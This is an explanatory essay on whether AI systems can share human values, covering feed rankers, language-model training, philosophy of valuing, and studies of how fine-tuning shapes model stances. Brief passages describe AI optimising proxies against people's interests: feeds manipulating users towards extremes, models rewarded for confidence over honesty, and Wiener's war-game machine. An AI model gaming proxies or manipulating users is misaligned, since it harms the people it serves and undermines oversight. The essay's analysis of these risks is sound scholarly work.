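# Can AI systems share human values? Training data, objectives set by people, and unintended side effects

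## How people's choices enter an AI system, and the argument that it is only a tool

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing concerned with systems that do tasks for which people need judgement, such as translating a text, recognising a face or choosing which news item a reader sees first. Engineers build most of today's systems by choosing an objective, rather than by writing them rule by rule. The objective is a quantity that a computer can calculate and that distinguishes success from failure. The computer repeatedly adjusts the system to raise this quantity, or to lower it if it measures error. This process is called optimisation, a term that also covers the simpler task of picking the best-scoring output from several possible ones.

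Human values, in the ordinary sense, are things that people treat as worth pursuing or protecting, such as health, honesty, friendship and a say in public affairs. AI systems now affect many of them. A system serves a value when its results further that value, as a route planner does when it helps a parent get home by bedtime. Whether the system could also share the value, as a friend might, is a separate and disputed question. One familiar answer is that it could not, because people choose what the system optimises and supply the data it learns from, and the result is a tool.

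To judge that answer, we need to know which parts of a system people choose and which parts they let the data determine. The program that orders posts on a social media feed and the language model behind a chatbot are useful cases because engineers build them quite differently.

### Building a feed ranker

On any day a large platform holds far more posts than one user could read, so a program called a recommender system selects which ones to show. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* points out that outsiders know a good deal about how these systems work, though public debate tends to treat them as black boxes.

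People at the company first decide which recorded actions the system should predict, such as a click, a like, a reply, a share, or the number of seconds a video plays before the user moves on. These are collectively called engagement. Companies record engagement automatically and in enormous amounts, but nobody records whether a user was glad, a week later, to have read something.

The company then trains a model, which here means a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. For each post that a user saw, the company's logs record some facts about the user, some facts about the post and what the user did. The model uses the facts about the user and the post to calculate a probability for each behaviour, such as a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 0.5 per cent chance of a reply. The training program compares these probabilities with what the user did and adjusts the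 values slightly to reduce the error. After many millions of corrections, the model also predicts fairly well for posts that were not in the logs.

When somebody opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts, the model makes its predictions for each, a formula combines the predictions into one score, and the app shows the posts in order of score. X, formerly Twitter, describes this design in the notes to its published code. Its For You feed draws candidates from accounts the user follows and from a worldwide pool of other posts. A single model, derived from the Grok language model, predicts engagement for all of them, and the score is a weighted combination of the predictions. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* dates the announcement to 20 January 2026 and reports that the system ranks posts by these predictions instead of by hand-engineered features, which are signals that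 engineers choose and define themselves.

A design of that kind relies more on data, but people still make many of the decisions. They decide which behaviours count, how heavily each one weighs, where candidates come from, what the filters remove, and what the feed is for. Tech Policy Press' *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* names four settings that designers can adjust: usage intensity (from commenting and sharing to watching and browsing), specificity, novelty, and the timeliness of the content. Each involves a hard trade-off, and in this framework the designers' choices about these settings are the biggest influence on what using the platform is like.

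The data determine whatever engineers do not specify. Suppose a nurse's feed shows her three posts about a local quarrel before a photograph of her niece. That order comes from the model's predictions, not from a rule an engineer wrote. In the logs, people with a history like hers tend to reply to such posts, so the model predicts that she will too.

A ranker of this sort has two objectives. During training, the objective is to minimize prediction error. When the system orders posts, the objective is to maximize predicted engagement. Even if the model predicted every click correctly, it would still be an open question whether engagement was a good basis for ordering posts.

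### Building a language model

A language model is a neural network (a model made of many layers of simple calculations) that engineers train first to predict text and then to answer people. For the first stage, called pretraining, engineers collect a very large body of text, including web pages, books and computer code. The training program feeds the network part of a passage, and the network assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next word. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The program adjusts the network's values to reduce the penalty, then repeats the process with more text. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) likewise describes language models as very large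 networks trained to predict the next word in a sequence.

People choose the network's size and design, the penalty for wrong predictions, and which text to collect or discard. The network learns everything else from regularities in the text. These include grammar and facts, but also how an apology usually goes, what people praise and what they are ashamed of. Nobody lists these regularities for the network. It learns them because they help it predict the text.

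After pretraining, a network continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may add four more, because the web contains many questionnaires. In the second stage, post-training, engineers make the network usable, and they have three main ways of doing this.

People can write or select examples of good answers to a range of requests, then train the network on them with the same next-word penalty as before.

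Engineers can use human comparisons to train a language model. A rater reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Engineers train a second model on many thousands of these judgements so that it can score any answer, then adjust the language model towards answers that score highly. In this case, the second model learns the objective from human judgements.

Developers can also use automatic checks to reward a model, where such checks exist. If the model's code passes its tests or its arithmetic is correct, the training program makes the steps that led to that result more probable.

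In post-training, people decide who rates the answers and on what instructions, which answers to use as examples, and what the tests check. How the raters' verdicts carry over to the millions of requests they never saw depends on the data. Even on the requests they did see, the result can differ from what people intended. A company may tell its raters to prefer honest answers, but the training program receives only their verdicts, so if raters often mistake confident answers for honest ones, confident answers will score higher.

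### From Wiener's warning to Russell's criticism of fixed objectives

The worry about such slippage predates both kinds of system. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, discussed a program that played checkers (draughts). The simplest game-playing programs of his day gave fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces won and the freedom to move, and chose the move with the highest total. The checkers program also went back over past games to work out which weights fitted the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. People had chosen the factors and defined what counted as winning, but the program derived the weights from its record of games.

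Wiener drew two lessons from machines like this. The first was that the public was wrong to believe, as he found many people did, that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it". He also thought this belief was dangerous, because people took it to mean that they could always correct a machine. A learning program can find strategies its designer did not foresee and act on them faster than the designer can understand them.

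The second lesson is now better known. Wiener wrote that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot stop in time need to be certain that it is "the purpose which we really desire", because something that only resembles what they want could do great harm. In one of his examples, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a machine learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games whose rules for winning do not match what the country wants, and it wins on points at the cost of national survival.

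Later writers often quote Wiener's warning without his reason for it. He was writing about machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene before the action is complete. A feed is a milder case, since its engineers can change the weights whenever they like. The warning applies to them to the extent that the feed's effects are slow to appear or hard to undo.

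Sixty years later, Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) turned the warning into a criticism of his whole field. Russell argues that AI researchers took a reasonable account of human intelligence, in which people are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives, and applied it to machines. But "machines, unlike humans, have no objectives of their own", so people have to provide some. In what Russell calls the standard model, people build a machine that optimises, give it an objective and let it run. He finds the same scheme in control theory, where engineers minimise a cost function, in economics, where the quantity to maximise may be welfare or profit, and in statistics, where a learning program minimises a penalty for wrong predictions. Language models are pretrained in this last way.

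Russell objects that people can almost never write down what they want completely and correctly, except in artificial settings such as a board game. A weak machine with a faulty objective does limited damage and its owners can reset it, but a very capable one achieves the faulty objective. Russell stresses that people will have put the harmful objectives in themselves, so the danger doesn't depend on a machine becoming conscious and inventing its own goals.

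Russell uses the feed as his example of harm already done. He claims that an algorithm that maximises clicks does best by changing its users so that their clicks become easier to predict, and that it pushes them towards extremes because people with extreme political views are more predictable. He lists a resurgence of fascism among the consequences. That is a very large causal claim, and the mechanism he describes needs a system that selects posts for their effect on later clicks. A ranker that only sorts posts by the engagement each is likely to get now does not do this. It might still drift in the same direction as engineers retrain it on logs that its own choices have shaped, but that would have to be shown by measurement.

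Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. The machine's task would be to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain what they are, using human behaviour as evidence. In a simplified mathematical version with one person and one machine, the machine then has a reason to ask permission and to let the person switch it off, because an attempt to switch it off is evidence that the person does not want its next action. Post-training by comparisons also infers people's preferences from their choices, but engineers commonly train against the resulting score as if it were final.

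Even in the remedy, the preferences belong to people. In *How to make AI that works, for us*, a BBC Science Focus article for general readers, Russell compares a machine that decides on behalf of many people with a moral government. He says the two face similar problems, except that the machine "has no preferences of its own".

### The argument in numbered premises

From remarks like these one can build an argument about values, and it has a simple form.

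1. What a current AI system pursues comes from objectives and data that people supply.
2. A system whose ends all come from others is a tool, and a tool holds no values.
3. To share a value with someone is to hold that value oneself.

Therefore current AI systems can serve human values but cannot share them.

The first premise is about engineering, and its plausibility depends on what "comes from" means. If it means that people wrote down whatever the system pursues, the premise is false of both the feed ranker and the language model, for the reason Wiener gave about checkers. The designers of a language model did not write down the habits of apology and blame that it takes from its training text. The premise therefore has to make a weaker claim, that everything the system pursues traces back to material and choices that people provided. That claim is much easier to defend, but the second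 premise must then also hold for ends that no person chose or even knew about.

The second premise is a philosophical claim about where values can come from. A thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees because somebody turned the dial, and few people would say that the thermostat values warmth. According to the premise, the same is true of every system whose goals come from outside it, however complicated the system is. People usually contrast a tool with an agent, which acts on goals attributed to it. AI textbooks use "agent" more loosely, for anything that perceives and acts, and Russell explicitly includes thermostats. Being an agent in the textbook sense therefore does not settle whether a system is more than a tool.

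The third premise rules out a weak sense of "share", in which a guide dog and its owner share the aim of crossing the road because both end up on the other side. The conclusion follows from the three premises together.

People who make this argument usually also claim that, if the system has only the ends people gave it, how well it serves their values depends on how closely its objective matches what they value. The match is rarely exact, because the objective must be something a computer can calculate. Engagement and a rater's verdict on two answers are both proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for something people care about and cannot measure directly. The claim about matching objectives to values needs only the argument's first premise, so someone who thinks that a language model does hold values could accept it too, and would have the same reason to examine closely what the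 training rewarded.

Russell asserts the first premise, and much of his later work is about the practical claim. He does not argue for the second and third premises in these writings. He does not need them, because his subject is control, and a machine with a bad objective is dangerous whether or not it values anything. The public that Wiener described in 1960 held a cruder version of the whole argument without having studied how the machines worked.

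The view that an AI system is only a tool has a clear appeal inside a company that builds such systems. Staff can often trace a feature of the feed to a weight that somebody set, and when the feed does harm, the tool view holds that person responsible. The view also explains failures without assuming malice in the machine. For example, Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner by doing what its program specified. And when a language model writes "I care about honesty", a defender of the view can reply that people selected and rewarded answers of that kind, so the sentence would appear whether or not the model cared.

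## What it means to share a value

The argument that AI is only a tool depends on the assumption that sharing a value requires holding it. This is true of only some kinds of sharing, so the claim is hard to judge without definitions of "share" and "value". "Value" is harder to define because people who build AI systems use the word to mean several different things.

### Values, preferences, goals, norms and objectives

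Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write his letter of resignation after a row with his manager. His instruction is to write the letter. His intention is to get a letter that won't jeopardize his reference. His request reveals a preference for leaving over staying. But if he knew the firm was about to offer a year's pay for voluntary redundancy, he would prefer to wait, so his informed preference is different. His interest, meaning what is good for him, may be to keep his salary until he finds another job. He also values his self-respect, and will continue to whether or not he resigns.

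Alignment research tries to make AI systems act on what people want or value. Writers in the field have considered whether a system should follow people's instructions, wants, interests or values, which can call for different actions. If a man asks for help with a letter he may regret sending, a chatbot that follows his instruction writes it, while one that looks after his interest suggests that he wait a day.

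Goals, norms and objectives also differ from values. A person can finish pursuing a goal, such as getting the letter sent, but not a value such as self-respect. A norm is a rule that a group expects its members to follow, such as giving a month's notice, and people often follow norms they think are pointless. The chatbot's objective might be the share of drafted letters that users accept without changes.

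Engineers most often use preferences in place of values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a thin concept, because it records that somebody ranks one option above another but not why. Words such as "honest", "healthy" and "funny" express thick concepts, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. A rater may prefer one answer to another because it is more honest, or because it is shorter or more flattering. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that preferences bundle values indiscriminately with other signals. Someone may want to watch one more video because they love the subject or because they are too tired to get up.

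The loss is easy to see in the formula that engineers commonly use to infer preferences from choices. It is called Boltzmann rationality, and it gives the probability that a person chooses option c as

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here U is utility, a number for how much the person prefers an outcome, E is the expected value, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If two answers differ by one unit of utility, the rater picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 88 per cent when β is 2. When β is 0, the rater chooses at random. Engineers use the proportion of raters who chose each answer to calculate the gap in utility. The same proportion gives the same gap, whether raters chose an answer for its honesty or its flattery.

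Some values are also hard to express as a score that a program adds up moment by moment. For example, the worth of an act can depend on a promise the person made last week, and the score can reflect that only if engineers include the promise in the description of the present moment.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options under separate concepts, such as honesty and kindness, then weighs the results against each other as far as possible, and then decides. In this model, people apply their values when they evaluate the options and form a preference by weighing the results.

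### How alignment researchers use the word

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to find out which notion of value the field relies on. They started from four heavily cited papers on training models with human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citations and discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two co-authors read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defined value, whether it treated values as measurable, and whether it said whose values it meant. Each question allowed two answers, plus "not applicable" for unclear cases.

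In one review, 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values. Even so, 90 per cent treated values as measurable, and 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them. Only 9 per cent based values on principles, and 91 per cent did not name a particular group whose values a system should follow.

These figures are less reliable than they look. Annotators agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined value, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.22. They agreed 53 per cent of the time on whether a paper's notion of value was thick or thin. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85 per cent, but the figures in their table average about 70. The 82 per cent also partly reflects how the papers were selected, because papers that cite work on learning from human feedback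 will naturally talk about preferences.

The finding about definitions is more reliable, because even if every paper on which two annotators disagreed did define the term, most papers in the sample still would not.

### What valuing involves

Most philosophers who write about valuing begin by separating it from wanting. Harry Frankfurt starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish the craving would stop, but a father who wants to see his daughter's school play would be sorry to notice that desire fading. For Frankfurt, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Reasons of Love*, this commitment to one's own desires distinguishes caring from not caring.

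Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so adding one does not explain why it should represent the person's own view. He looked instead to the person's judgement of what is worth doing. In his example, a squash player who is losing badly briefly feels a strong urge to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, but sees nothing good about doing it.

Michael Smith opens *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) with a difficulty about judgement. A judgement that an act is right seems to express a belief, but anyone who makes the judgement also seems bound to have some motive to act on it. Motives consist at least partly of desires, and if beliefs and desires are separate states, it is hard to see how a belief could guarantee a desire. Each claim is plausible, but together they appear to conflict. Someone who gives up the link between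 judgement and motive has to allow that a person could correctly judge honesty to be good and be entirely unmoved by it. This matters for AI because a system might classify honest and dishonest acts perfectly without any tendency towards honesty.

In *Equality and Tradition*, Samuel Scheffler treats valuing as a combination of belief, emotion and readiness to act on reasons. A person who values a friendship believes that it is worth having. She tends to have feelings about it, such as pleasure at a visit and hurt at a slight, and thinks those feelings fitting. She is also ready to treat facts about the friendship as reasons, so her friend's illness counts in favour of cancelling a holiday. Svavarsdóttir (2020), *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, gives a similar account, in which valuing is an attitude that grounds dispositions of motivation, emotion and deliberation that are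 stable across times and circumstances. Helm, in *Freedom of the Heart*, goes further and gives the emotions a central part in determining what a person values.

A system without feelings could in principle meet many of these conditions, though it could not feel hurt or relief. It could represent its own tendencies and act to preserve some of them, which is a version of Frankfurt's commitment. If machines can make judgements and have reasons at all, it could also act on its judgement of what is worth doing despite a pull in another direction, as Watson's squash player does when he keeps hold of his racquet. It could also treat facts as reasons consistently, including in new situations.

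How much a lack of feeling matters depends on whether feeling is part of valuing or only its usual sign in humans. We would doubt a man who claimed to value a friendship but felt nothing when the friend died, which suggests that feeling is part of valuing. But a woman in a deep depression may feel nothing for her children and still get up every morning to look after them, and few people would say that she has stopped valuing them. Someone who thinks valuing requires emotion can reply that she still has the disposition to feel and that the illness blocks it. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that a system that never had the disposition can value anything.

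A person or system holds a value if it treats something as worth pursuing or protecting for its own sake, does so consistently even under pressure to do otherwise, and counts facts about that thing as reasons to act. The words "for its own sake" exclude cases like one in Petersen (2020), *Machines learning values*. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, learned to protect its queen, but only because queens help to win games, and it gives the queen up whenever a sacrifice wins. Petersen's own test is looser. He counts a system as valuing something if its inputs, internal processing and behaviour combine in the right way, and he admits that bees and robot vacuum cleaners are borderline cases. The looser test is enough for his purposes because his concern, like Russell's, is safety.

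### Four senses of sharing

People can mean four things when they say that two parties share a value. One party may serve a value that the other holds, by producing results that fit it. It may represent the value accurately, so that it can tell which results fit the value and which conflict with it. It may hold the value itself. Or the two may hold the value jointly, which takes more than each holding it separately. Two strangers who both love the same stretch of river each hold the value separately. If they form a group to look after the river, they care about its health together, so each can expect the other to turn up on Saturday and can complain if she doesn't.

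| Case | Serves the value? | Represents it accurately? | Holds it? | Holds it jointly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat and a family's comfort | Yes, as long as the set temperature suits them | No, it registers only temperature | No | No |
| A feed ranker and a user's friendships | Sometimes, when a friend's news comes top | No, it predicts clicks and replies | No, friendship has no place in its score | No |
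| A lawyer and the family pride of a client she dislikes | Yes | Yes, well enough to plead it in court | No | No |
| A nine-year-old and honesty | Mostly | Roughly, with trouble over white lies | Yes, if she owns up when nobody would have found out | Yes, once she and her parents expect it of each other |
| A chatbot and honesty | When its answers are true and do not mislead | To a fair degree | Disputed | Disputed |

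The lawyer is the most useful case for the argument about tools. She understands what her client cares about, perhaps better than he does, and works late to protect it, but she would be glad never to hear of it again. If she does not share his pride in it, despite understanding and serving it fully, then sharing a value in this sense must require holding it oneself.

The child shows that someone can share a value in one sense without fully sharing it in the others. She can hold honesty as a value while only partly understanding it, and she may act on it clumsily, for example by telling her grandmother exactly what she thinks of the present.

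Of the chatbot's four entries, its grasp of honesty is the easiest to support. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative words by imitating human text, but that the models still have limited ability to reason with complex combinations of concepts. Whether such a system holds any values is a separate question that depends on what a tool can be.

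The premise that sharing a value means holding it is therefore true in one ordinary sense of "sharing". It is false when sharing means serving or representing a value. When sharing means holding a value jointly, each party must hold the value, but that alone is not enough. The argument still works if its defenders use the first sense throughout, but its conclusion that a chatbot cannot hold our values does not imply that it cannot understand or serve them. The opposite mistake, which is at least as easy to make, is to treat a company's evidence that its product serves users' values well as a reason to think that the product cares.

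### Agreement on old cases and disagreement on new ones

Two parties can agree about every case they have met and still not share a value, because they may disagree about the next one. For example, two colleagues who have never told a lie at work may understand honesty differently. One thinks it means never saying anything false, and the other thinks it means never leaving someone with a false belief. They agree for years, since most lies break both rules. Then a customer asks whether a used car has been in an accident. The first colleague knows that it has, but replies, truthfully, that he has driven it every day for a year without trouble. The second colleague would consider this dishonest because it misleads the customer.

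Many different rules fit any finite list of past verdicts, so no such list can rule this out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a deliberately silly example in which someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. A sensible explanation is that she likes apples more than oranges. But a utility function that awards one point for exactly that sequence of purchases fits her behaviour just as well, though it doesn't help predict what she will buy next time.

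The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, thinks that this problem will become more serious as AI systems encounter situations that people have never had to judge. His main example is manipulation. Everyone agrees that brainwashing is manipulative, but people agree much less about emotional rhetoric. A system that could predict how a listener would react to every possible wording would constantly have to judge what counts as manipulation, in cases that no salesman or parent has faced. It could not always ask the listener, because its wording of the question might determine the answer.

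Carlsmith also doubts that there is always a correct way to extend a concept. Whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments may depend on how we develop our existing moral ideas, and several ways of developing them may be equally reasonable. People may still want the extension to be their own, made in a way they would endorse on reflection.

Two people can share a value without reaching the same verdict in every conceivable case; otherwise, no two people would share any. Carlsmith doesn't require identical verdicts either. He imagines a machine with a slightly inhuman concept, "schmonesty", which overlaps heavily with honesty, and argues that such a machine could still be honest enough in the cases that actually arise. Similarly, friends share a value if they apply it in similar enough ways that they can still argue about their differences, and each can recognize that the other's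 reasons count. A record of past agreement is evidence that they share the value, and stronger evidence if the cases were varied and some were hard.

### Values that conflict

The difficulty grows when a choice involves more than one value, as choices usually do. A doctor who values both honesty and kindness has to decide how much to tell a frightened patient. People who share values can still come into conflict. A brother and sister may both care about their father's safety and independence but quarrel over whether he should keep living alone.

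To compare people's values, psychologists need a list of values and a way to measure how much each one matters to a person. Shalom Schwartz developed one of the best-known schemes. In the summary by Smart and colleagues, Schwartz regards values as beliefs closely tied to emotion that guide what people choose to do. He holds that the basic kinds are the same across cultures and that an adult's values tend to stay fixed over time. The refined version of his theory distinguishes 19 values, including independence of thought, stimulation, achievement, personal security, tradition, humility, caring for people close to one, and concern for nature. Schwartz arranges them in a circle in which neighbours tend to go together and opposites tend to conflict. For example, someone who gives great weight to dominance over others usually gives less to equality.

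In the usual questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to form her own opinions, and rate how much each person is like them. Some respondents rate every value as important, so researchers subtract each respondent's average rating from her scores to get a profile of her relative priorities. Researchers have also used the 19 values to label posts in social media feeds.

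Smart and colleagues call the theory "ultimately monistic", meaning that it reduces value to a single dimension, because it resolves conflicts between values by ranking them by importance. That seems too harsh, since ranking 19 values still leaves 19 values. Their more serious criticism is that ethnographic work finds values depend more on situation and culture than a fixed list allows. High scores for "tradition" in two countries may reflect quite different ways of life.

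Even a perfect profile would not determine how to rank two options that serve different values, and the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that sometimes nobody could rank them. Her small-improvement argument, in *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002), considers a choice between careers in accounting and skydiving where neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, any improvement to one should settle the choice. But if the accounting firm adds a slightly better pension, the chooser is usually no nearer to a decision. So the careers were not equal, and neither was better than the other.

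Chang's chaining argument is meant to rule out the reply that the careers are incomparable. It begins with a skydiving career so miserable that accounting is clearly better, and improves it in tiny steps until it is the attractive one. The careers were comparable at the start, and it would be odd if one tiny step made comparison impossible. Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". A critic may distrust the chaining argument because it resembles the old puzzle about how many grains make a heap.

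Another reply is that one career is better and the chooser doesn't know which. This explains many hard decisions, but it is less convincing when the chooser is the authority, as when she tries to say which of two quite different drinks she enjoys more. Chang adds a practical difference in *Human in the Loop!*. When people are uncertain, or the options cannot be compared, nothing about the options makes it wrong to toss a coin. But she thinks a coin toss is the wrong way to choose between options on a par, such as having children or devoting oneself to a career.

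If Chang is right, any system that gives each option a single score has a problem. Of any two numbers, either one is greater or they are equal, so single scores cannot represent parity. A system that records the two careers as equal will switch its recommendation because of the pension. Chang told Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) that the three-way division into greater, less and equal may suit lengths and weights but does not suit values.

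Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They give the example of a person choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. They point to methods that score each value separately and can leave some pairs of options unranked. Chang would not be satisfied with this, because a machine would treat an unranked pair as incomparable. She wants machines to identify hard choices as such and bring in a person when one arises.

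### What "human values" can refer to

It is hard to find a set of values that all people hold and that is specific enough to guide a machine, though the phrase "human values" suggests that all people share a single set. Schwartz's list may come close to naming the kinds of things that people everywhere care about. But the brother and sister who quarrel about their father would agree on the whole list, and that would not help them settle the quarrel.

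In practice, the phrase often refers to something much narrower. Smart and colleagues quote a 2022 paper by researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, who wrote that their training procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

A larger and more varied group would be an improvement, but its members would still disagree. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine three ways of settling what a system should say: collecting moral judgements from a crowd, training on human comparisons, and writing down principles for the model to follow. MINT's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)* summarises their argument that, where people reasonably disagree, none of these methods gives developers enough reason to think the resulting answer is correct, or enough authority to impose it on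 those who reject it. Carlsmith also doubts that there is any privileged point of consensus for the phrase "human values" to refer to. He treats "whose values?" as a question that each project has to answer for itself.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems instead with standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Such standards are closer to norms than to values. People who disagree about religion or politics can still agree on what an assistant may do, much as they agree on what a pharmacist may do. The system could follow that agreement without holding anybody's values.

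Whether an AI system shares human values is easier to answer for one value and one group of people at a time. It makes sense to ask whether a chatbot shares its users' concern for honesty, and in which of the four senses. Asking whether it shares human values as a whole sets a standard that no person meets, since anyone who holds some of those values firmly will reject others that their neighbours hold.

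## Where an AI system's values come from

The argument that AI is only a tool starts from the claim that whatever a current system pursues comes from objectives and data that people supply. Researchers can test much of this claim by changing the objectives or data and seeing how the model changes. They cannot directly observe what a model pursues, so they study its expressed values, meaning the values its answers and choices suggest, whatever the underlying cause.

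The claim that AI systems get their values from training would be false if models expressed values that nothing in their training could explain. Experiments have found little evidence of such values. They have found many cases in which training gave a model values that differed from the ones people put in or wanted it to have.

### How example answers shape a model's stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed language models through post-training to find out when their stances on public questions changed. They started with 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries. Many asked only for facts, such as the current rate of immigration, so the researchers kept questions that call for a judgement, such as whether a country should stop immigration. They sorted these into 11 topics and took 50 from each, which gave 550 questions.

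The model under study wrote five answers to each question. A second model, GPT-4o, then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic T as the average of these probabilities over all its answers:

v(T) = average of [P(support), P(neutral), P(oppose)]

If a model's value on immigration changes from (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), its support, the first number, has drifted by +0.2. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 classifications by hand and found 92 per cent agreement. This definition of a value is limited because it includes a model's stance but not the reasons for it.

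The researchers trained four pretrained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. They used two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that a language model generated.

The choice of dataset made a large difference. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of the smallest Llama model's answers by 0.38, and the share came close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and raised support by 0.15. The datasets differ in the same way. When Bhatia and colleagues sampled examples on related topics, 72.3 per cent of the WildChat examples were neutral, while 67 per cent of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

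Developers use both datasets to train models to follow instructions, and nobody compiled either one to teach a view on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote its answers and tended to avoid taking sides. If so, this tendency passed from one company's chatbot to models from two other companies through a dataset of conversations on many topics. People were involved at every step, but none of them decided that a Llama model should be neutral on immigration.

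The next stage of post-training usually relies on comparisons between answers. Bhatia and colleagues tried three methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a separate scoring model and adjusts the language model to maximise

score of the answer − β × distance from the starting model

where the distance measures how far the model's probabilities have moved since this stage began, and β sets how much that movement costs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and a variant called SimPO do without the scoring model. They directly raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

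Bhatia and colleagues report that preference training on two popular sets of comparisons did little to change the stances that fine-tuning had set. On abortion, no stance's share changed by more than 0.13. But on climate change, PPO raised support by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27, both larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration stances. A safer summary is that preference training usually moved stances less than WildChat had, and by amounts that varied with the topic.

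The likely reason is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. To check this, Bhatia and colleagues had a model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then made two versions of the data, one with the supporting answers marked as preferred and one with the opposing answers. With this data, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 when supporting answers were preferred, but moved the model only partway when opposing answers were preferred, a stance it had rarely expressed before. SimPO raised support by 0.15. PPO had almost no effect until the researchers lowered β. An engineer who chooses between these methods based on cost or stability therefore also affects which values the model expresses.

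Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar finding in a commercial system. Researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the released models. They scored similarly on ethical dilemmas, on refusals of harmful and harmless requests, and on a programming task that offered a chance to cheat. The researchers had not expected this result and do not claim that it holds for other companies' models. Because the tests concern safety rather than political opinion, they support Bhatia and colleagues on the importance of fine-tuning, but not on any particular stance.

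### What a model learns from mixed opinions

Even if a model takes its stances from its data, it may not reproduce them in the same proportions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, keeping those on which the majority answers of two groups fell on opposite sides of the scale. There were 200 such questions for Democrats and Republicans, 156 for college graduates and people with no more than a high school education, and 104 for evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

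The researchers trained models on reworded versions of half the questions. For each pair of groups, they built eleven training corpora with the same questions but different answers. The share of examples giving the first group's majority answer ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and the rest gave the second group's.

To describe the result, Liu and colleagues count how often the trained model gives each group's answer, n₁ and n₂, and calculate an agreement score:

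Agr = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

An Agr score of 0.5 means the model agrees with each group equally often. The amplification score measures how far the model exaggerates the larger group's share of the corpus. If p is the first group's share, the amplification score is Agr − p when p is above 0.5 and p − Agr when p is below 0.5.

For example, Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement score of 0.72 after supervised fine-tuning on a corpus with 60 per cent Democratic answers, so its amplification score was 0.72 − 0.60 = +0.12. With 40 per cent Democratic answers, the agreement score was 0.26, so the model exaggerated the Republican majority by 0.14. On the education questions, a corpus with 80 per cent graduate answers produced a score of 0.97. The other group's view made up a fifth of the training examples but almost disappeared from the model's answers.

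Liu and colleagues compared five training paths that all began with supervised fine-tuning. Some continued with DPO, some with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and some with both. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a question, eight here, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. On questions the training had covered, the models on average exaggerated the corpus's imbalance in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, pair of groups and training path. On other questions, they still leaned towards the larger group, but usually by less than the corpus did.

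Part of the exaggeration arises because Liu and colleagues recorded only the model's most probable answer. If 60 per cent of the examples give the Democratic answer to a question, a model that has learned this perfectly assigns that answer a probability of 0.6, but its most probable answer is Democratic every time. When they used the full probabilities, the exaggeration shrank on every path, most of all after supervised fine-tuning, but remained. Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering brought the scores close to the proportions in the corpus. Adding five times as many general-knowledge questions to the training did not remove the exaggeration.

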